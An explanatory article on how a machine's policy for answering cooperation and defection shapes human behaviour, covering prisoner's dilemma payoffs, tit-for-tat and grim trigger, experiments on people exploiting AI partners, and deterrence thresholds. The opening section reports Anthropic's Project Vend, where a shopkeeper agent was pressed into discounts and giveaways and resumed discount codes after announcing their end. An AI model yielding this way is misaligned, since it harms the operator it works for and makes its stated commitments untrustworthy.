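# How a machine's response to cooperation and defection changes what people do

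## The dilemma and the policies a machine can follow

A response policy is a rule that determines what a machine does next, given what a person has done so far. Designers need such a rule wherever a person and a machine can both gain by cooperating but either could gain more by taking advantage of the other, as when an automated car meets another driver on a narrow road or a program haggles over prices. Researchers study the problem mainly through simple games from economics, in which people play for small sums of money against a programmed partner.

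In the spring of 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a language-model agent, meaning a large language model that chooses moves and writes messages, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent picked the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office messaging system, but the shop did not make money. The customers, Anthropic's own staff, soon found that the agent gave way when they pressed it. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, they talked it into numerous discount codes, used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted, and got free goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent said this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but went back to offering them within days.

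In a second phase, Anthropic added newer models, better tools and another agent to act as manager. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. The customers were unusual because many were testing the agent for fun, but bargaining research has found similar behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite earlier work in which people exploited language-model negotiators simply by persisting.

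A customer who knows that the shop always gives in has no reason to stop asking. If the shop refused everything, it would also lose the customers with a fair complaint. The usual way to work out what a machine in the shop's position should do instead is to reduce the situation to two moves, cooperation and defection.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, devised the game in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess and incriminate each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version closer to trade. Two people each own a cap that the other would prefer, and each must decide whether to hand it over or keep it. Both prefer a swap to no swap, but each does better by keeping their own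 cap, whatever the other does.

A player cooperates by choosing the action that benefits both sides (handing over the cap) and defects by choosing the one that benefits themselves at the other's expense. The payoffs below are commonly used.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 3 each | Person 0, machine 5 |
| **Person defects** | Person 5, machine 0 | 1 each |

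The temptation payoff, T, is the 5 that a lone defector earns. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, is 3. The punishment for mutual defection, P, is 1, and the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator, S, is 0. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most researchers also require R to exceed the average of T and S. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

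In a single round, the person does better by defecting, whatever the machine does. If the machine cooperates, the person gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the machine defects, the person gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same reasoning holds for the machine, so two players who follow it get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing only its own move.

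The payoffs stand for whatever each side cares about. In experiments they are usually money, but a person who would feel bad about cheating may value the 5 at less than 5. In practice, the machine's payoffs belong to whoever runs it.

### Why repetition matters

A single round gives the machine no chance to respond. When the same two partners meet again, one move can affect later ones, and a person tempted by the 5 has to consider what they will lose later by taking it. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, describes this as the basis of direct reciprocity, the form of cooperation that depends on repeated interactions between the same individuals.

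When both players know which round is the last, they have a reason to defect in every round. If the last is round 100, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Their choices in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so defection pays in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. People do not reason this way in practice. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play 100 rounds, the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that a game of indefinite length is a different game, which can be treated as having a fixed chance of ending after each round.

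The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that the same two partners play another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ is 0.5 and 10 when δ is 0.9. For an office shop, δ is high with a regular customer and near zero with a passing tourist. When δ is 0.9, a person playing with a machine that always cooperates can expect a total of 30 points from always cooperating and 50 from always defecting.

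A machine that always defects also gives the person no reason to cooperate, since cooperating earns 0 a round and defecting earns 1. Both machines ignore what the person does. Repeating the game can lead to cooperation only if the machine's next move depends on the person's last one. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because if each side expects the other to keep defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

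### Writing a policy down

A policy can depend on all earlier rounds, but much of the theory uses memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, fully describe a memory-one policy. In the table, 1 means "always cooperate next", and 0 means "always defect next".

| Policy | After both cooperated | After machine cooperated, person defected | After machine defected, person cooperated | After both defected |
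|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the policies except unconditional defection normally open by cooperating. Tit-for-tat, which did best in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, then copies the person's previous move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection, with a probability the designer chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* sets this probability at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). When T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the table uses 1/3.

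Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, after which it always defects. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both sides made the same move in the previous round.

Suppose a person cooperates once, defects twice and then cooperates three times. Machines following three of the policies would respond as follows, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

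| | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Person's total | Machine's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person's moves** | C | D | D | C | C | C | | |
| Unconditional cooperation | C | C | C | C | C | C | 22 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C | C | 15 | 15 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | 9 | 19 |

If the person had cooperated in all six rounds, each of these machines would have too, and the person would have earned 18 points. The two defections therefore gain the person 4 points against unconditional cooperation, but lose 3 against tit-for-tat and 9 against grim trigger. Win-stay-lose-shift would play C, C, D, C, C, C, and the person would still earn 18.

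Grim trigger's 19 points are misleading because the table holds the person's moves fixed. Few people would keep cooperating with a machine that had stopped doing so. If the person defected from round 4 onward, the grim-trigger machine would finish with 7 points, fewer than any machine in the table. A policy's score depends on how people react to it, which theory alone cannot predict.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, consider players who occasionally make the wrong move by accident. When two grim-trigger players meet, one mistake ends their cooperation for good. Win-stay-lose-shift differs from grim trigger in only one of the four numbers, but two players who follow it both defect in the round after a mistake and then both return to cooperation.

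Baek and colleagues also separate memory-one policies from the narrower class of reactive policies, which look only at the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat is reactive, but grim trigger is not, because its response to a person's cooperation also depends on the machine's own move in that round. The probabilities can also be finer than those in the table. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), one computer program cooperated with probability 0.182 after a person had exploited it and 0.364 after both sides had defected. Another cooperated with probability only 0.692 after mutual cooperation.

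Some useful policies need a longer memory. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it has to track two rounds. A full memory-two policy takes 16 probabilities to specify. Gradual tit-for-tat punishes for longer with each new defection, so it has to count defections.

A language-model agent has a response policy even if nobody wrote one. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent had no rule to yield to persistent customers, but a customer who pushed could predict fairly well what it would do.

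### How negotiation compares

Concessions in a negotiation can have the structure of the dilemma. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, includes a job offer in which a recruiter and a candidate disagree on some issues and agree on others. Skilled negotiators look for concessions that matter little to them and a lot to the other side. Suppose each party can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If both concede, each gains 2, and if neither does, each gains nothing. If only one concedes, it loses 1 while the other gains 3. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in a prisoner's dilemma.

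Disclosing priorities carries a similar risk. Yang and Nyarko describe a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. If the buyer admits to the deadline, the seller can hold out for more money. The seller may also want to close quickly but hides it for the same reason, so neither discovers that a fast sale would suit both. Disclosure could benefit them both, but whoever discloses takes the risk. Once they have agreed on a price, the deadline loses most of its value as leverage, and both can be frank without much risk.

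When a deal depends on a promise, one side has to move first. A customer may offer to buy regularly in return for a discount today, and the shop must give the discount before it finds out whether the customer meant it. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used a trust game with this structure in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. The first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player.

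In the prisoner's dilemma everyone knows which move is defection, but Baumann (2022) observes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that this is often unclear in bargaining, because there are many ways to share the gain from a deal. Two standard solutions can disagree about what is fair. Suppose two parties have 10 points to divide, the second party cannot take more than 6, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gain in proportion to the most that each party could have got, which gives 6.25 and 3.75. A demand for 6.25 by the first party is therefore greedy by the Nash standard but fair by the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard. A machine that retaliated against every demand above an equal split would sometimes punish people who thought they were being fair.

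Negotiators also talk, and much of what they say is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Buyers have reason to understate the most they would pay, and sellers to overstate the least they would accept. Either side can also leave, which the optional prisoner's dilemma adds as a third move with a payoff between P and R. If leaving is worth 2, a person facing a defector does better to leave than to defect in return, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. A negotiating machine therefore needs a policy that also covers which demands count as unfair and when to end the talks.

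### Two reasons for defecting

A person may defect because they expect the machine to defect and do not want to end up with nothing, or because they expect it to cooperate and want the 5. Only the second is exploitation, which means defecting against a partner one expects to cooperate. Baumann measures the two incentives separately, calling P − S "fear" and T − R "greed". With the payoffs used above, fear is 1 and greed is 2. Kitts, Leal and colleagues use the same terms in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (2016) and stress that they refer to differences between payoffs, not to what players feel.

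Other games separate the two incentives to defect, fear and greed. In Stag Hunt, no payoff is higher than the one from mutual cooperation, so fear is the only reason to defect. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome, which leaves greed as the only reason. In the trust game, the first player has only exploitation to fear, while the second already knows that the first has cooperated and so can defect only out of greed.

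In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects out of fear makes the same move as one who defects to exploit the machine, but the best response can differ. A machine that cooperates reliably gives a frightened partner a reason to stop defecting, but it also gives an exploiter a reason to keep exploiting it, as Anthropic staff did with their AI shopkeeper.

A machine partner might strengthen the wish to exploit, since people may not believe that exploitation can hurt a machine. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that the wish may be stronger because people don't see a machine's cooperation as a compromise between its interests and theirs. A machine partner might also weaken the fear of being exploited. *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies* raises the possibility that people read no intention into a computer's defection and so do not take it as a breach of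 trust.

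## Finding out why people defect against machines

A designer needs to know whether people defect against a machine out of fear or to exploit it before changing how it responds, because the wrong remedy can make the problem worse. Suppose drivers keep cutting in front of an automated car. Pushing back would confirm the fears of drivers who cut in because they expected the car to push ahead of them, while yielding more readily would reward those who cut in because they expected it to brake.

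Counting defections doesn't show whether people defect to exploit their partner or to protect themselves, so researchers also ask people to predict their partner's move. Someone who predicts cooperation and defects anyway is exploiting the partner, while someone who predicts defection may be defecting in self-defence. Researchers also need a comparison group with human partners, because people mistrust and exploit one another too. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human.

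### Separating mistrust from exploitation

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines than with other people, using nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. People might expect less cooperation from a machine and defect to protect themselves, or they might expect as much cooperation as from a person but be more willing to take advantage of it.

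Each participant played one game, once, on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, for a bonus of up to $2. Because they played only once, participants had no need to worry about retaliation or reputation. They knew whether their partner was another participant or an AI agent. The instructions usually described the agent as software being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, as people are. The agent cooperated as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other. In eight of the nine experiments, participants also predicted their partner's move and rated their confidence in the prediction.

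The payoffs for defecting differed between the games. In the trust game, the second player could take 100 points instead of 70 by leaving the first with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 70 each and mutual defection paid 30 each, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 100 and left the cooperator with 0. Chicken had the same payoffs, except that mutual defection paid 0 and cooperating with a defector paid 20. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation paid 100 each and defection paid 50 whatever the partner did. Each point was worth two cents.

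| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 51% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from AI partners as from human ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They cooperated clearly less with AI partners only where they could profit from the partner's cooperation. The largest drop was among second players in the trust game, who could not be exploited because their partner had already moved. First players, who risked exploitation, trusted the AI as often as they trusted a human.

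The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is weaker. The 13-point gap was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for lower cooperation with the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of cooperating with an AI relative to a human runs from 0.33 to 1.01, just including 1, which would mean no difference. Still, this game is the most useful for separating the two motives, because both could influence players' choices. Readers can use the published counts to compare each player's prediction with their choice.

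| Prisoner's dilemma | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation, cooperated | 42 | 28 |
| Expected cooperation, defected | 17 | 24 |
| Expected defection, cooperated | 7 | 8 |
| Expected defection, defected | 34 | 41 |
| Total | 100 | 101 |

Among people who expected defection, about one in six cooperated, whether their partner was a human or an AI. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human but only 54% with an AI. If the people facing the AI had kept their own expectations but acted on them as people facing humans did, about 45% would have cooperated. Slightly lower expectations therefore account for about 4 points of the 13-point gap in overall cooperation, and greater readiness to exploit a cooperative partner accounts for the other 9.

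Designers should also consider mistrust, because 41 of the 65 people who defected against the AI predicted that it would defect. Exploitation explains most of the difference between human and AI partners, but most people who defected against either kind of partner expected defection in return. Some of those 41 might have defected anyway, because defection pays more in this game whatever the partner does. Others may have predicted defection to excuse their own, as the researchers paid nothing for accurate predictions. The order of the two questions did not affect how often people cooperated.

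In the trust game, a first player who cooperates may simply want 70 points instead of 30, so a second player who keeps everything is not necessarily exploiting kindness. Karpus and colleagues designed their ninth experiment, the Reciprocity game, to rule out this motive. The first player can stop or pass the decision to the second player, who can stop or pass it back. The second player gains nothing by passing it back, so doing so is purely kind. The first player then chooses either two stars for each player or four for themselves and none for their partner. Each star is worth 50 cents.

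Most first players began by passing the decision on (86% with a human partner and 91% with an AI), which suggests they expected kindness from both. When the partner was kind, 21 of 49 people shared the final payoff with a human, but only 11 of 51 shared it with an AI. Those who took everything from the AI also reported significantly less guilt than those who took everything from a human.

### Whether it matters who receives the machine's earnings

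In most of these experiments, the AI's points were worth nothing. A person who took 100 points and left the AI with none made nobody poorer, so the choice might have been sensible rather than selfish. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in two replications that told participants the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the trust game, but cooperation rose in Chicken, which the researchers attribute both to weaker exploitation and to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

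*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory experiment from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, compared human partners with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in single prisoner's dilemmas, but less likely to do so in games with a fixed number of rounds. The researchers also recorded people's expectations. Those who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit the agent than a human partner.

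Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that people divided money with a machine very differently when a human would receive its earnings. Of the 1,198 people in their US sample, 899 made decisions. Some played a dictator game, choosing 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a passive partner. Others played a game in which the partner moved first, either settling the division or leaving it to the participant. Leaving it to the participant could be kind or unkind, depending on the sums. The researchers varied what they told participants about who would receive the partner's earnings, and measured how often participants chose the less selfish division.

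| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | No information given | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

The researchers also estimated that, to make a worse-off partner £1 richer, people would give up about 53p if the partner was human, about 31p if it was a machine with a person behind it, and almost nothing if no person stood to gain. People reciprocated kind moves by a machine with a human beneficiary much as they reciprocated a human's, but not when the machine had no human beneficiary or when they knew nothing about one.

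The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they made different comparisons. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared a human partner with a machine acting for a human. That comparison can show whether people still penalize a machine that has a beneficiary, but not whether they would penalize it more without one. Von Schenk and colleagues varied whether the machine had a beneficiary. Having one closed more than half of the gap between how often people shared with a human and with the machine, leaving a difference of about 6 percentage points. A beneficiary could therefore have reduced exploitation in the Spanish experiment too, without ending it.

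They still disagree about reciprocity, most likely because of the number of rounds. Participants in the American experiment made 30 decisions but got no feedback between them, so no choice could affect what the machine did next. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player also has to guess how the partner will respond to a defection. If people think a machine is less likely to retaliate, they have more reason to exploit it, even when a human benefits from the machine's choices. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would fit the Spanish finding that the penalty appeared only in repeated games.

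The fixed number of rounds could also matter. Each player has a reason to defect just before the other does, and people may time this differently with a machine. The American participants also knew exactly what division they were choosing, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma chooses without knowing the partner's move. The studies differed in country and setting too. An experiment that varied both the beneficiary and the number of rounds would show which of these differences matters, and von Schenk and colleagues call repeated play an important next step.

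### Japan and the United States

The penalty also varies between countries. Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar stakes, and compared the results with those from the 604 Americans in the earlier experiments.

| Cooperation rate | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
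|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Participants in Japan cooperated with the AI more than those in the United States did, but greater trust in it does not explain the difference. Among second players in the trust game, 70% in Japan had expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83% in the United States.

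The researchers had predicted at least some exploitation in Japan and found no statistically significant sign of it, but the study may have missed it. When they combined second players in the trust game with people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% cooperated with humans and 61% with the AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The evidence that Japan differs from the United States is stronger, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance.

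The timing also complicates the comparison, because the American data date from early 2019 and the Japanese data from the summer of 2021, during the pandemic. Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only country of residence, and note that language, economic circumstances or politics could explain the result. Two games played once are too little evidence to conclude that Americans exploit machines and Japanese people do not.

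### Why people exploit machines more readily

People may defect against machines because they like to beat them. Stag Hunt tests this because a player who expects the partner to cooperate can finish ahead by defecting, but only by giving up 50 points. Among people who expected cooperation, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small drop to lower confidence that the AI would cooperate, which would mean it reflects mistrust rather than a desire to win.

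People might instead treat machines as they treat members of another social group. In earlier experiments with the same games, people cooperated less with outsiders because they expected less cooperation from them. The American results do not fit this pattern, because people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human.

#### Nobody to hurt

The explanation with the best experimental support is that defecting against a machine has no human victim. When von Schenk and colleagues changed who received the money, people's behaviour changed too. The lack of a victim may also have affected many other results, because in 132 of the 160 earlier studies whose instructions they examined, participants were told nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings.

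People who gain by taking from a machine may fill that gap with the convenient belief that nobody loses. Among participants who received no information, 41.9% said afterwards that nobody got the machine's money. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no decision to make and therefore nothing to justify. Of these, 18.2% thought nobody got the money. Another 21.4% thought the experimenters kept it, a belief shared by 3.8% of the players.

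The lack of a victim cannot fully explain why people defect against machines. Americans shared less with a machine even when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. In Japan, people cooperated with an AI about as often as with humans, even though nobody benefited from its points.

#### Less guilt

People who exploited a partner in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI, while Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI. Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting a human as about exploiting an AI. They also felt more disappointed and less happy than Americans after exploiting the AI.

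This matches the pattern of cooperation but does not show that guilt caused that pattern. The researchers measured guilt after the game, and only among people who had exploited their partner. People who would have felt worst about defecting had probably cooperated, so the averages leave them out. Americans who exploited a human also felt only mildly guilty on average, so their guilt had little room to fall with a machine.

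Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a review of 162 studies that compared human partners with machines performing equally well. Moral engagement, which includes guilt and moral intentions, was 0.38 standard deviations lower with machines. The lower guilt could itself have another cause, since people have less to feel guilty about if they think nobody was hurt.

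#### Less of a mind

People may also think that machines cannot suffer or make real choices. Zhou and colleagues found that people saw machines as having less agency (the capacity to act intentionally) than humans. The average difference was large (0.71 standard deviations) but varied greatly between studies. It was smaller and not statistically significant when people interacted through a computer, as they do in most of the games described here.

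Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may see a machine's cooperation as a program doing what it was built to do, which leaves no sacrifice to repay. In their experiments, people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit. These answers are consistent with the idea but do not test it directly.

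An experiment in China casts doubt on a simple link between mind and cooperation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, after a short exchange of messages. Some partners were humans, and others were agents built on the language model GPT-4. The researchers instructed the agents to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interest against the common one but slightly favoured its own.

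Students who knew their partners were machines rated the cooperative agents above humans for agency, but cooperated with them less than with humans. They rated the fair agents below humans for experience, the capacity to feel, but cooperated with them about as much as with humans. Perceiving more agency in a machine was therefore not enough to make students cooperate with it as much as with a human, and they did not always cooperate less when they thought it had less capacity to feel.

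#### Different norms

People may also follow a rule that taking advantage of a machine is acceptable. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes this as an unequal obligation, in which people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return. The American results fit that description closely. Karpus and colleagues also cite a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles in traffic than human-driven ones.

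Wang and colleagues paid students for correctly estimating how often other participants cooperated. These estimates predicted a student's own cooperation better than any rating of the partner did. Students with fair agents gave high estimates. Among those with cooperative agents, some expected other participants to return the cooperation, while others expected them to exploit it. But the students made their estimates after ten rounds of play, so they may have assumed that other people had behaved as they had.

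These causes can reinforce one another. Someone who thinks a machine's losses hurt nobody may feel little guilt about causing them, and may assume that other people feel the same. The experiments described here directly varied only one cause, who benefits from the machine's gains. It is also the cause a designer can most easily address, by saying truthfully who loses when the machine does.

### When the penalty disappears

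The penalty varies, so a designer cannot apply the same one to every forecast. It was small or absent in the American experiments when cooperation served the person's own interest, as it did in Stag Hunt and for the first player in the trust game. It did not appear in the single prisoner's dilemmas in Spain, where the machine acted for a human, and the Japanese experiments did not detect one.

Zhou and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between human and machine partners in strategic economic games. The estimate was 0.09 standard deviations lower with machines (95% confidence interval from 0.18 lower to 0.01 higher). Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game, was 0.65 standard deviations lower with machines. The strategic gap may be smaller because the average mixes situations where people can exploit a partner with situations where they cannot. In the American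 trust game, combining the two roles would hide much of the second players' exploitation. Willingness to rely on the partner hardly differed between humans and machines, which supports the finding that mistrust is not the main cause of the penalty.

In the Chinese experiment, the penalty depended on how the machine behaved. Students' cooperation rate with fair agents did not differ significantly from their rate with humans. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents and about one standard deviation lower with selfish ones. The cooperative agents almost never defected, and students saw the result of every round, so they could learn that exploiting these agents was safe. The fair agents sometimes defected, even after agreeing to cooperate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to a partner who is willing to cooperate but may stop. They did not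 vary the defection rate separately from the rest of the agents' instructions, so the agents' messages or other behaviour may also have mattered.

Communication alone does not remove the penalty, since all three kinds of agent exchanged messages. The penalty also occurs in repeated games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment on chat in repeated games, describes it as clearest in one-shot games without communication, but the Spanish participants showed it only when the game was repeated. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when players in groups saw only anonymous totals, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label on a partner did not.

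Incentives may affect people's choices more with some machines than with others. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas of indefinite length against learning algorithms, some of which imitated people while others maximised their own profit. Game theory gives a threshold above which cooperation can be in a player's interest in these games. This threshold predicted people's choices better when they faced a profit-maximising algorithm than when they faced one that imitated people.

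## Calculating whether a policy makes cooperation pay

A designer can calculate whether a response policy gives a person a financial reason to cooperate. The calculation assumes that the person knows the policy and cares only about their own points. The designer finds the person's best reply, which is the way of playing that earns them the highest expected total. If no way of playing earns more than cooperating in every round, the policy makes cooperation pay. Real people often depart from these assumptions, but if a policy fails this test, anyone who works out how to exploit it can earn more by defecting in some rounds.

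Unconditional cooperation by the machine never makes cooperation the more profitable choice for the person, because defecting earns them more in every round and doesn't reduce what they earn later. The gain from defecting grows as the expected relationship gets longer. With the usual payoffs, the expected gain from constant defection rises from 4 points when the continuation probability, δ, is 0.5 to 20 points when it is 0.9.

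δ can also account for impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ is the chance of another round or a discount on later payoffs. If a customer has a 90% chance of coming back and values a point at the next visit at 0.8 of a point today, δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. δ can also fall suddenly. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) quotes an account of manufacturers on the edge of bankruptcy, whose best customers stop paying and complain of poor quality or late delivery because they no longer expect to do business with them.

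### How much future a threat needs

Grim trigger is the simplest threat to analyse. A person who always cooperates with it earns R in every round, an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A person who defects at once earns T in the first round. The machine then defects for good, so the best they can do is defect too and collect P in each later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

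R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs this is 2/4, or 0.5. Defecting gains the person 2 points now and loses them 2 points in every later round. When δ is 0.5, there is on average one later round, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Defecting later does not help, because the game has the same chance of continuing after every round.

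No policy that starts by cooperating can deter defection at a lower δ than this. However harsh the policy, someone who always defects gets T in the first round and at least P in every later round, while someone who always cooperates never averages more than R.

Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the person does, which gives the person another option. They can defect, cooperate during the one round of retaliation, and then defect again. This earns them T, S, T, S and so on, an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Cooperating throughout is at least as good when

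δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 here. The defection gains 2 points. In the next round the person gets 0 instead of 3, but only if there is a next round, so 3δ has to be at least 2.

Tit-for-tat must also deter constant defection, which earns the same against it as against grim trigger and so requires a δ of 0.5. Axelrod proves that no other checks are needed. Because tit-for-tat responds only to the person's last move, the best move after one defection is the best move after every defection, and the same is true after cooperation. The person therefore has only three plans worth comparing, and the table gives their expected totals.

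| Person's plan against tit-for-tat | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.75 | 7.50 | 30.00 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5.21 | 7.81 | 26.32 |
| Always defect | 5.25 | 6.50 | 14.00 |

When δ is 0.6, grim trigger would keep this person cooperating, because defecting against it would earn 6.50 and steady cooperation earns 7.50. Tit-for-tat would not, because alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.81. After defecting, a person can restore tit-for-tat's cooperation by giving up 3 points, whereas grim trigger never cooperates again.

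This difference depends on the payoffs. Alternating is the harder plan to deter only when R − S is smaller than T − P, that is, when greed (T − R) is larger than fear (P − S). This is true of the usual payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, greed and fear were both 30. If people played that game repeatedly, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both need a δ of only 3/7, or about 0.43.

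A more patient policy may fail to deter defection. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a person who alternates earns 5 for each defection and 3 for each cooperation, and is never punished. Axelrod shows that a policy that never defects first can resist exploitation only if it has some chance of retaliating against the first defection, even if the retaliation comes late.

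Even a policy that answers every defection can fail to make cooperation the better choice. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates again after both sides defect, so a person who defects twice earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as for cooperating twice. But the 5 points come in the first round and the second round may never happen, so defecting has the higher expected score whenever δ is below 1.

For other memory-one policies, a computer can find a best reply by brute force. At least one best reply always makes the same choice, cooperate or defect, after a given outcome of the previous round. With four possible outcomes and two possible opening moves, there are 32 such plans to compare.

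The calculation is harder when one policy has to suit several partners. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) searched for the best policies against 152 randomly chosen pairs of memory-one opponents. A program that also remembered its opponent's first two moves always did at least as well as the best memory-one policy, and often better. A machine that meets different kinds of people may likewise gain from remembering each person's first moves.

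### How often a machine can forgive

Never forgiving would deter defection best, but players sometimes defect by mistake. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* show that if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of players who made random errors. As the philosopher Patrick Grim recounts, the eventual winner was generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. But the more often a machine forgives, the less people lose by defecting, and if it forgives too often, they gain more by exploiting it than by cooperating.

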